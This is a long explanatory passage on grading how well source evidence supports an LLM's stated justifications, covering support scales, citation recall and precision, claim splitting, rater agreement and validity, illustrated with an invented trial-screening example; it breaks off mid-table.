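# How to score a model's justifications against evidence, and how far to trust the scores

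## What is scored, and why anyone scores it

People often ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give reasons for its answers. When those reasons are based on a source, such as a patient's record or a web page, a grader can check them against the source and score how well it supports them. The *decision* is the model's answer, label, forecast or recommendation, which can be right or wrong. The *justification* is the set of reasons the model states for its decision; many papers call it a rationale or an explanation. The *evidence* is the source text or data that the grader checks the justification against.

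An *alignment score* is a grade, on a short ordered scale, for *support*, the degree to which the evidence backs a justification. "Alignment" here does not refer to making AI systems act on human values. A person who assigns these grades is a *rater*, and a language model that assigns them is an *LLM judge*.

Scales with three levels are common. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running programme for testing search systems. The systems tested search a document collection and write an answer with citations. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compare each sentence with the passage it cites. They record full support if the passage backs all of the sentence's information, partial support if it backs some of it, and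 no support if the passage is irrelevant and backs none. In one example, a sentence about COVID-19 disrupting sports training is scored as having no support because it cites a document on college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport.

### An example: screening a trial

In an invented example, reviewers are conducting a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on a medical question and assesses their results together. They want trials that randomised adults (assigned them to treatments by chance) and followed them for at least 24 weeks. A model screens the candidates and has two passages about one trial. According to passage P1, the trial randomised 212 adults. According to passage P2, follow-up lasted 12 weeks, with an extension to 26 weeks that 61% of participants entered. The model excludes the trial because it "randomised 212 adults [P1] but followed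 them for only 12 weeks, with no extension [P2]". The reviewers count the extension and include the trial.

The justification makes three claims. P1 supports the claim about 212 randomised adults, and P2 supports the claim about 12 weeks of follow-up. P2 contradicts the claim that there was no extension, and the exclusion depends on that claim. On the TREC scale, the justification as a whole is rated partial support. A justification whose only error was writing 221 adults instead of 212 would get the same rating, even though that error would not have affected the exclusion.

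This setting occurs in practice. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that sends each study's title and abstract to an LLM and stores a probability that the study belongs in the review, the model's reasons, and the text passages behind them. Reviewers see all of this beside the abstract when they confirm or override the model. The displayed reasons and passages could be a starting point for grading how well the passages support the reasons.

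### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A grader who looks at the excluded trial could be asking any of four things.

| Question | What the grader compares | Answer for the excluded trial |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision right? | The decision with a trusted answer | No: the reviewers include the trial |
| Does the evidence support the justification? | The justification with P1 and P2 | In part: P2 contradicts "no extension" |
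| Does the justification persuade a reader? | The justification with readers' reactions | Probably, if the reader never opens P2 |
| Does the justification report what drove the model? | The justification with the process inside the model | Unknown |

Whether the decision is right is a separate question from whether the evidence supports the model's statements. If the reviewers had a stricter rule and counted only follow-up that every participant was due to complete, the exclusion would be right, but the statement about the extension would still be false. If the model had described both passages accurately and then misapplied the 24-week rule, its decision would be wrong even though the evidence fully supported its description.

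Measurements on real systems diverge in the same way. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) covers systems that match patients to clinical trials, including an existing LLM matcher it labels ZSPM. Running on GPT-4.1, ZSPM agreed with the reference decision on 82.8% of 552 patient–trial pairs. A clinician who read its rationales for 16 pairs gave them a mean of 4.25 out of 5 for how well their claims could be traced to the patient's chart or to a stated policy. But when the researchers edited patients' records so that ZSPM's stated grounds for rejection no longer applied, it reversed its decision in only 26.6% of cases. The three figures come from different samples, the editing test used its own prompt, and a clinician's audit found about a fifth of the edits faulty. The last figure is therefore rough, but it could not have been predicted from the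 other two.

Persuasion is the property most often mistaken for support, because it is easy to ask readers what they think of an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation reflects how the model works. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that citations can persuade without supporting anything. The study collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers by search-equipped models. For some 800 conversations, an LLM checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The study then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. This is a correlation, and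 answers with many citations may differ in other ways that voters like. The audience also matters. *SciArena* (2025), which used a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations.

Ratings of clarity have the same weakness. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports a pilot with three expert reviewers in which 99% of the model's explanations for included passages, and 95% for excluded ones, earned the rating "clear" or "highly clear". An explanation can be clear and still be false, as "With no extension" is.

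Persuasive rationales can still be useful. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), some human screeners changed their decisions after reading the model's rationale, because it drew their attention to information they had overlooked. In one review, both human evaluators had missed a paper that was mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, exactly the subject the review was looking for. The evidence supported the rationale in that case, but readers have to check the evidence to know that.

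A justification has *process faithfulness* if it reports what led the model to its decision. Comparing the justification with P1 and P2 cannot establish this. In the trial example, the model may have rejected the study on seeing "12 weeks" and added "no extension" only to complete the sentence, or it may have reacted to something else in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and argue that human judgement of an explanation can never establish process faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their judgement measures plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. Researchers can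 test process faithfulness indirectly, for example by editing patient records as described above, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

The word "faithfulness" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean fidelity to the model's reasoning. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EviGen*, a system that writes rationales for clinical predictions, use it to mean that the patient's record supports the claims. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, combine both meanings in one rating item, which asks whether "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence" supports the rationale, so a rater could answer yes on either ground. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness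 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse the two meanings. Readers therefore need to know what the graders compared the rationale with before they can interpret a "faithfulness" score.

A justification can also be compared with the decision it accompanies. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checks whether a model's written rationale supports the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a piece of code. The judge is told to ignore whether the code is correct. The trial justification would pass such a check despite the problem with its reasons. Twelve weeks with no extension does fall short of 24, so the exclusion follows from the reasons given.

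Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, considers models that explain people's decisions and recommends crediting a model with the strongest claim its evidence warrants. Accurate predictions are evidence that the model predicts well, and high plausibility ratings are evidence that its explanations are plausible. By the same rule, an alignment score is evidence about whether a justification is supported.

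### Who uses the scores

People who evaluate search and question-answering systems want to rank them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human and LLM grades on nearly 11,000 sentence–passage pairs from 45 submissions. The cited passage is treated as true in grading, so a sentence that accurately repeats a mistake from the web page it cites earns full support. This is appropriate when the goal is to check whether a system represents its sources accurately.

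Clinical researchers want to be able to check individual predictions. The children's records that Li, Burre and colleagues used to predict autism and ADHD averaged more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) each, far more than a clinician could reread to check one prediction. Their system attaches a verbatim quotation and a reference to every reason, so that the clinician can go straight to the relevant note. They warn that a reviewer may put too much trust in a wrong rationale because it is fluent and well cited. Their pilot shows that this is hard to test. Seven medical students gave the system's rationales an average of 3.49 out of 5, against 3.34 for ordinary LLM rationales, but the students could not see the patient records and had to assume that the quotations were genuine. Their ratings are therefore evidence about usefulness and trust, but not about whether the records support the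 rationales.

An auditor examines a decision after the fact and wants to be able to contest it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* gives the case of a rejected loan applicant, who should learn the true reason for the refusal and what to change before applying again. The applicant needs more than a well-supported justification, because an accurate reason that did not produce the refusal would lead them to fix the wrong thing. Auditors also need records. The screening tool described earlier logs the model, settings, prompt version and time of every run.

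Trainers also use the score as part of the reward that training pushes a model to increase. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained to write long research answers with citations. During training, an LLM judge grades how well the cited snippets support each claim (1 for full support, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none), and the grade counts toward the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) says that rewards based on the final answer alone have limitations, so its reward also covers the factual steps leading to the answer and whether cited web pages support them. A badly designed score leads an evaluator to misjudge a model, but it does more harm in the hands of a trainer, because training builds its faults into the next model.

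### Scale, anchor, reliability, validity

An alignment score is *ordinal*, meaning that its levels have an order but no known distances between them. Full support is better than partial support, and partial support is better than none, but the scale doesn't establish that partial support is exactly half as good as full support. Giving it 0.5 in the training reward is therefore a design choice.

Each level needs an *anchor*, a written description of what earns it, because the label alone doesn't define the level. At TREC, full support requires the passage to back all of the information in the sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another training method, requires only "most information" for its "fully supported" level. For partial support, it requires more than half, with a small portion missing or contradicted. P1 and P2 back two of the three claims in the trial justification, which is both most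 of them and more than half, so a judge using DEEPRUBRIC's anchors could defend either grade. At TREC, the judge could give only partial support.

A single score can also measure too many things at once. *CAREAgent* (2026) sets out several criteria for the reasons given for clinical orders, each scored from 0 to 5. One criterion, "consistency", combines agreement with the patient's record, agreement with a reference answer, and freedom from internal contradiction, so a reader can't tell from a score of 3 which of these went wrong.

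Once the anchors are written, the scores can be checked for reliability and validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines *reliability* as whether a measurement can be repeated and *validity* as whether it is correct. Reliability here covers both *agreement*, which is how far different raters or judges give the same item the same score, and *repeatability*, which is how far one rater or judge gives it the same score a second time. Each has its own statistics. Raters and judges can disagree even on short texts. Thakur and colleagues quote a sentence claiming that the singer Taylor Swift grew less naive and more discerning about relationships as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after one break-up. The human judge found no support for the sentence in the passage, while the LLM judge found partial support.

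Validity is harder to establish, because raters can agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way. For example, five raters might all take "support" to mean that every claim has a citation to a passage on the right subject. They would all give the trial justification full support, and would do so again a week later, even though P2 contradicts it.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found something close to this in real data. They had an LLM read 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation and score each from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. Over five runs the scores were almost identical, with agreement above 0.99 where 1 is perfect. The organisations behind the submissions had also answered survey questions on the same three topics, but the correlations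 between the LLM's scores and those answers were very weak, from 0.029 to 0.176. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that the scores are worthless, because their prompt picked up how prominently a concern featured in a public document, while the survey questions were about how strongly the organisation held it. A business association, for example, may have reasons to stress in public a risk that it rates lower in a questionnaire. The scores may well be a fair measure of public emphasis, but they fail as a measure of what the organisations reported in the survey.

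## Choosing the unit to score and the evidence to score it against

A rater who grades the whole justification for excluding the trial on a three-level scale marks it as partially supported. The same text gets different results if the rater instead grades each sentence together with its citations, or splits the text into separate factual claims and grades those.

| Unit | What the rater grades | Result for the excluded trial |
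|---|---|---|
| Whole justification | All the stated reasons at once | Partial support |
| Sentence with its citations | One sentence, against P1 and P2 together | 0 of 1 sentences has full support |
| Separate claim | 212 adults; 12 weeks; no extension | 2 of 3 claims have support |

The sentence score depends on punctuation. If the model had written three short sentences, each with its own citation, two would have passed, and the score would have risen from 0 to 67% with no change in content. Sentence scores therefore favour models that write short sentences. Claim scores avoid that problem and show where the error is. But a reader could take 67% to mean that the justification is mostly sound, even though the exclusion depends on the claim that failed.

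### Splitting the text into claims, and weighting them

Claim scores depend on how finely someone splits the text. A justification with three claims, two of which pass, scores 67%. A scorer can split one of those claims, "Randomised 212 adults", into three: the trial was randomised, it had 212 participants, and they were adults. Four out of five claims then pass, and the score rises to 80%.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the method of splitting an answer into claims affects its score. The study used 300 answers to medical questions, which an LLM had expanded from doctors' replies. FActScore, which its developers had tested on biographies, split them into an average of 28.6 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for MedScore and 3.9 for VeriScore. An LLM judge then checked the claims against the doctors' original replies and found support for 81% of FActScore's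 claims, 93% of MedScore's and 94% of VeriScore's. The figures fell to 45%, 63% and 65% when the evidence was a collection of medical literature.

Some of the gap comes from extracted claims that weren't in the answers. One answer said that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore turned part of this into "The tests are rare", which drops the "if". In a hand check of three answers, raters accepted about 14 of FActScore's 75 claims as valid and 28 of MedScore's 39. The sample was very small, and MedScore's developers ran the check. VeriScore, by contrast, extracts too few claims. It returned none for 15% of the answers, so its high scores partly reflect what it left out.

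Even after a clean split, every claim has the same weight, so the version whose only error is 221 adults instead of 212 would also score two out of three. A rater can separate the two cases by giving less weight to a claim, like the headcount, when the decision would still follow if that claim were false. With a weight of 1 for the headcount and 3 for each of the others, the real justification scores 4/7, or 57%, and the one with the wrong headcount scores 6/7, or 86%.

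The weight of 3 is arbitrary, and a score of 57% still doesn't show that the exclusion has lost its basis. It is safer to report, next to the unweighted score, whether every claim that the decision depends on has support. The real justification fails this check, and the one with the wrong headcount passes. To identify those claims, the rater needs the decision rule. Under the stricter follow-up rule mentioned earlier, for example, the extension would not matter.

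*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) extracts from each long research report only the claims that state a conclusion, which in effect gives everything else an importance weight of zero. This suits a study of overstated conclusions, but it would miss a wrong dose in a supporting sentence.

### The "according to the source" test

The rater needs a test for support, whatever the unit. Much current work uses the test from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", whether or not what *P* says is true.

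The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until it is rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whether the output was understandable before they saw the source, because raters who can see the source tend to fill in what the model left vague. The raters then graded the whole output and failed it if any part was unsupported, if the wording was misleading, or if it omitted important context. Under that instruction, "followed them for 12 weeks [P2]" could fail even though P2 gives that figure, because the statement leaves out the extension.

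Two measures built on this test are now standard for text with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as follows:

- *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that get full support from their citations.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. In early 2023, raters who checked four commercial search engines found that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall) and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision).

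Precision needs a rule for citations that each support only part of a sentence. In Liu and colleagues' example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit. Both citations count as correct because the two sources together support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. If the two together did not fully support the sentence, neither citation would count as correct.

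Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. They use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which outputs 1 if one text entails another and 0 otherwise. A sentence passes on recall if its cited passages, joined together, entail it. A citation counts toward precision if its sentence passes on recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still can. The rule lets two sources that each support the whole sentence both pass, because writers often cite more than they need. But a source that supports half of the sentence counts as irrelevant when another supports all of it, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support.

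Under both definitions, the trial justification scores zero on precision as well as recall. P1 and P2 are the right passages to cite, but together they do not support the whole sentence, so neither citation counts. To interpret a citation precision figure, readers need to know which rule produced it, because *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same term for a much looser test. Its judge accepts a citation if the snippet supports "some key points" of the statement. P1 and P2 both do, so precision would be 100%.

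### Several citations, no citation, and inference

Recent evaluations of research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, handle these cases differently. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check on facts.

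That check compares a sentence with one cited page at a time. The cycling sentence could fail twice, once for each source, although the two sources together support it. This makes one of the study's main results hard to interpret. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, but a model that reads more pages may also write more sentences that combine them, and those would score lower under this check even if they were accurate.

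Papers also differ in how they score sentences without citations. Suppose the model had written, "Follow-up lasted 12 weeks. There was no extension [P2]." Liu and colleagues count only citations inside the sentence, so the first sentence fails, even though P2 supports it. They require a source for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, so the first sentence would pass. *DEEPRUBRIC* has an LLM decide whether an uncited sentence needs a citation, exempts transitions and summaries of claims already cited, and gives the rest a recall of 0. Each rule is defensible, but counting uncited sentences separately from badly cited ones shows readers how much of the score depends on which rule is used.

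Other claims can only be inferred by combining two passages. From P1 (212 adults) and P2 (61% entered the extension), a model could conclude that about 129 adults entered the extension, although neither passage contains that number. The AIS test allows such reasoning, and Rashkin and colleagues give the similar example of adding the running times of three films to get the length of a trilogy. They warn that raters may differ over the background knowledge involved. Here the rater has to assume that the 61% refers to everyone randomised, not just those who completed the first 12 weeks. Others can check that assumption if the rater writes it down.

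Some combinations go beyond what the passages imply. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that claimed three techniques together would keep a large model from becoming slow. The sources showed that each technique could reduce overhead in some settings, but none included a test of all three together, and each technique adds overhead of its own. A rater who graded the three techniques as separate claims could pass them all and miss the unsupported conclusion, so the conclusion needs its own line on the scoring sheet.

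### Cited passages, the whole file, or outside knowledge

An LLM judge does badly without evidence, because a false statement can read well. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user its passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages, it identified one that put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot. On 1,100 claims from existing benchmarks, three judges' accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 57% to 59% without the source document, compared with 50% for guessing. With the document, it was 78% to 80%.

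The narrowest evidence is the cited passage alone. Scoring against it tests whether a reader who follows the citation will find support for the claim, but it misses contrary evidence that the model did not cite. Suppose the extension had appeared in a third passage, P3, and the model had written only "followed them for 12 weeks [P2]". P2 would fully support that sentence, and a grader who read only P2 would not learn that the exclusion was wrong.

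Singha Roy and colleagues look for this kind of omission. For each conclusion, one LLM agent looks for support in every document cited anywhere in the report, and a second searches the same documents for anything that contradicts or limits the conclusion. A judge then grades how far the conclusion overstates the combined evidence. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially overstated, and for Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93% were. These rates are probably somewhat high, because a human rater agreed with the judge on 62% of the conclusions it graded as materially overstated. The method would miss P3 if the report never cited it.

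One likely cause is that agents cite pages they have not read. On one set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet.

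A grader can also check each claim against everything the model was given. That would catch P3, but it takes more work. *ConflictScore* (2026) compares every claim with every document separately, so 40 claims and 50 documents need 2,000 comparisons. Giving the judge all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models merge or overlook contradictory details in long inputs. Selecting passages may be a compromise. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text, with slightly more false alarms.

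Checking against the whole file can hide bad citations. If the model had cited P1 for the 12 weeks of follow-up, the claim would still pass because P2, which is also in the file, supports it, even though P1 doesn't mention follow-up. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, check support and citations separately. Their judge first looks for support anywhere in the material an agent received. If there isn't enough, the judge labels the sentence a hallucination. If there is, the judge checks whether the support came from text that had a citation, and then whether the agent's sentence includes the citations it needs.

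They applied this to AI-Q, a research system in which several agents pass notes to a main agent that writes the report. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. A check against cited passages alone would have given all of them the same label, although most had support in the notes and needed better citations. The judge treats the notes as accurate, so when the main agent repeats another agent's mistake, the judge doesn't count it as the main agent's error. On 50 sentences, the judge's labels matched those of human raters 76% of the time.

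Even the whole file may be incomplete. Suppose the justification said that patients in the extension knew which treatment they were taking, and only the trial's public registry recorded this. A grader with P1 and P2 would mark this true claim as unsupported. That is the right result for a score of support, as long as nobody reports the claim as a factual error.

An outside source, such as a registry or a medical library, could confirm the claim, but it has gaps too. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the judge marked true claims false mainly because its search of the medical literature had found no relevant passage. Scoring against outside evidence can also give a model credit for a claim that nothing in its file supported.

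Scoring against an expert's reference answer, instead of only the source, can make grading worse. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check sentences from news summaries against the original article, and it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary beside the article, that rose to 70%. They suggest that the judge treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the human summary did not cover the same point. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped.

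For most justifications, it helps to record both whether the cited passages support each claim and whether the file as a whole does. If only the whole file supports a claim, the model needs a better citation. If only the cited passages support it, the file contains contrary evidence that the model left out.

### A test on fact-checking explanations

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) scored citations by how closely their placement matched raters' choices, rather than by asking raters directly about support. The researchers took 100 fact-checked claims, such as a rumour that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Three LLMs received each claim, the verdict and a selection of evidence passages, and wrote an explanation with citations. The researchers then removed the citations to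 one passage and asked five raters to pick the sentences that should cite it.

Raters see the whole explanation, so nobody has to replace pronouns before grading. GPT-4 got the best score, 0.74 out of 1, working from passages it had selected itself. But the method is a more direct test of where a citation belongs than of whether the passage supports the sentence. If the citation to P2 were hidden in a three-sentence version of the trial justification, a rater might well attach it to "There was no extension" because P2 is about extensions, and the model would get credit for a citation that contradicts its claim.

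Xing and colleagues also conclude that explanations cite more accurately when people select the evidence. When GPT-4 judged its own explanations, 31% had fully accurate citations if people chose the passages, against 9% if the model did. Human raters scored GPT-4's explanations lower with human-selected passages (0.63) than with model-selected ones (0.74), and found almost no difference for the other two models. The researchers attribute the disagreement to coverage, since the raters checked only one passage per claim while the judge checked them all. But on the same one-passage sample, the GPT-4 judge still scored human-selected evidence higher, 0.69 to 0.62. Coverage therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, and the case for human-selected evidence rests on the LLM judges' scores.

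## Writing the scale: how many levels, and what each one means

Published scales for support have two to five levels, and the justification for excluding the trial gets a middle grade on some and the lowest on others.

### Published scales side by side

The shortest scale records only whether the evidence fully supports a claim. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for finding unsupported statements in text that a model writes from given sources, sorts claims into "Fully Supported" and "Not Fully Supported", with a separate label, "Inconclusive", for claims on which the evidence conflicts.

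Three-level scales add a middle grade. Liu and colleagues' rater guidelines define full, partial and no support much as TREC does, but add an option for a source that both supports and refutes the statement. *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for film recommendation systems, uses four levels, with "contradicted" below "unsupported".

Five-level scales vary more. One type, used to check a text against a list of facts, runs from −2 to +2. The text gets +2 for stating a fact fully, +1 for mentioning it partially, 0 for omitting it, −1 for making a different claim that doesn't strictly contradict it, and −2 for contradicting it. Another type rates general quality from 1 to 5. The sample scale in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* gives a summary 5 if it follows instructions, is grounded in its source, and is concise and fluent, and 1 if it "is not grounded".

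| Scale | Result for the excluded trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (*VeriTrail*) | Not fully supported | One failed claim is enough |
| Three levels (TREC) | Partial support | P1 and P2 back two claims of three |
| Three levels and a mixed option (Liu and colleagues) | P1: partial; P2: supports and refutes | Raters grade each citation separately |
| Four levels (*SimInter*) | Partially supported or contradicted | Both descriptions fit |
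| −2 to +2 | 2 points out of 6 (33%) | +2 for 212 adults, +2 for 12 weeks, −2 for the extension |
| 1 to 5 for quality (Google Cloud) | 1, or perhaps 4 or 5 | Levels 2 to 5 all require grounding, but the text is fluent and concise |

The −2 to +2 scale works in the opposite direction from the others, because the rater starts with the facts in the evidence and looks for them in the model's text. Omissions therefore lower the score. If the model had written about the 12 weeks and left out the extension, its score would have risen to 4 out of 6, or 67%. A rater using a support scale would have found nothing false to mark down. This approach is useful for checking whether medical advice covers everything in a guideline, but a justification may properly leave out most of what its sources contain.

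### What "partial" can mean

Raters use the middle level, "partial", in at least three situations. Some of a justification's claims may have support while another does not, as in the trial justification. A single claim may also go further than its source. If the model had written "randomised 212 older adults [P1]", P1 would support the number but not the age. Finally, the rater may be unsure. Someone checking the inference that about 129 adults entered the extension might not know whether the 61% refers to everyone randomised, and might choose "partial" as a compromise.

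The model's developer should correct a false claim and tone down an exaggerated one, while a doubtful grade needs a second reader. A report that 30% of justifications had partial support doesn't show which of these responses they need.

Grading claims separately removes only the first ambiguity, as *SimInter* shows. An LLM played film viewers in interviews, which were then turned into profiles. Three graduate students judged whether the interviews supported 105 single claims from those profiles. Their most common rating was "partially supported", at 48.3%. In 32% of pairwise comparisons between students, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". The strictest student marked 24.8% of claims as supported and the most lenient 68.6%. The strictest seems to have wanted nearly the same words in the interview, while the others accepted a paraphrase. The guidelines hadn't specified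 which standard to apply.

The boundary with "no support" is also unclear. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), three annotators often confused "partially supportive" citations with "irrelevant" ones. Many items required specialist knowledge the annotators lacked, so they relied on keywords that appeared in both texts.

One alternative is to replace the middle level with named errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) has separate categories for wrong numbers, wrong names, claims that are too general, claims that are too specific and claims with evidence for only one part. Two annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.634 on 49 citations and 0.763 on another 15. This suggests that people can tell these errors apart fairly well, although both samples were small. Annotators had also created the errors in the larger sample by altering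 citations, which may have made them easier to recognise. Named errors are useful to someone trying to fix a model, but they have no natural order, so they can't replace a scale for ranking models.

### Contradiction and absence

Evidence can support and contradict the same text, as P2 does when it confirms the 12 weeks and refutes "no extension". The amount of evidence for a text and the amount against it are therefore separate quantities. A scale that runs from full support through partial support and no support to contradiction can't record both, because it treats contradiction as a degree of support lower than none.

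The order of the two lowest levels also depends on the purpose. An unsupported claim may be true and might only need a better citation, but a contradicted claim needs rewriting unless the source is wrong. For someone deciding whether to trust the exclusion, contradiction is clearly worse. For someone testing whether a model cites passages on the right subject, P2 is a better citation for "no extension" than a passage about headcounts. Raters also have trouble placing contradictions. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, annotators sometimes mistook contradictory citations for partially supportive or irrelevant ones.

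Merging "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" into one level loses information. Annotators for *VeriTrail* labeled these claims separately and had to supply the refuting evidence when they marked a claim as refuted. *VeriTrail* then combined both labels into "Not Fully Supported", which covered 26% of 560 claims. A reader can't tell from that figure alone how often the text conflicted with its sources. Researchers can merge separate labels after grading, but to split a single label they would have to grade the claims again.

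In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools that link each sentence of a summary to its source, people chose one of five labels: support, partial support, neutral, partial contradiction or contradiction. Someone checking the trial justification against P2 would have to pick either partial support or partial contradiction, although both apply. A separate yes-or-no field for contradiction avoids that choice because it can accompany any level of support. The field is worth having whenever the unit contains several claims or the evidence contains several passages, because support and contradiction can then occur together. With one simple claim and one passage, four labels are enough, as long as the analysis doesn't treat them as equally spaced points.

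Counting contradictions separately also keeps them visible when they are rare. In *SimInter*, 1.3% of all ratings were "contradicted", but the rate was 9.5% for claims about what viewers disliked in films.

### Anchors that mix several qualities

Google Cloud's sample scale words levels 4 and 5 almost identically, so a rater has no basis for choosing between them. It also combines four qualities in one number, which is a bigger problem. Level 3 is for a summary that is grounded but wordy and not fluent, so a summary can fall from 5 to 3 because of its style, even if the source supports it just as well. A grounded summary that is fluent but wordy doesn't fit any level. Google Cloud also publishes separate templates for fluency and coherence, which avoid this problem.

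The −2 to +2 scale has the same fault to a lesser degree. It gives +1 to both incomplete and ambiguous mentions, so a justification that clearly states only part of a fact can score the same as one that states all of it vaguely.

Scales written for justifications can be just as hard to interpret. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025), an LLM judge rated the reasons another model gave for assigning patents to technical categories. Level 3 of 5 was for reasoning that is "partially correct but has logical gaps or is not well-supported". A rationale could get a 3 for accurate facts with poor logic or for good logic with no evidence. The trial justification fits level 3 because one of its facts is wrong. It also fits level 4, "mostly logical and relevant, with minor flaws", if the judge considers the extension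 a minor point.

To check their scores, Yoo and colleagues had three people with experience of patent examination rate 1,000 rationales on separate 1-to-5 scales for internal consistency, fit with the category's definition, and technical plausibility. Separate scales help, but none of the written anchors covers whether the patent supports the rationale. A correct description of how an image-recognition network works would get a 5 for plausibility even if the patent contained no such network. The LLM judge, however, had instructions to compare the rationale with the patent's text. Its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings, but this is little evidence of the judge's accuracy because the judge and the raters were grading different things.

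*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) instead rates explanations with yes-or-no questions about separate qualities, such as conciseness, coherence and plausibility, and combines the answers into "good" or "bad". It leaves out "clarity" because the term was too vague. The separate answers showed that explanations by LLMs failed mainly for being too long and rarely for poor word choice, which a "bad" grade alone would not have revealed. The rubric checks whether an explanation offers plausible evidence, but a grader of support would still have to compare that evidence with the source.

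### An experiment with 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of numbers on a scale affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs each scored all 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on three scales. The students waited about a week or more between scales.

The researchers averaged the students' scores and the LLMs' scores separately for each item, then compared the two sets of averages using an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). An ICC of 1 means the two sets are identical. The ICC falls if the groups rank the items differently or if one group consistently gives higher scores.

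| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
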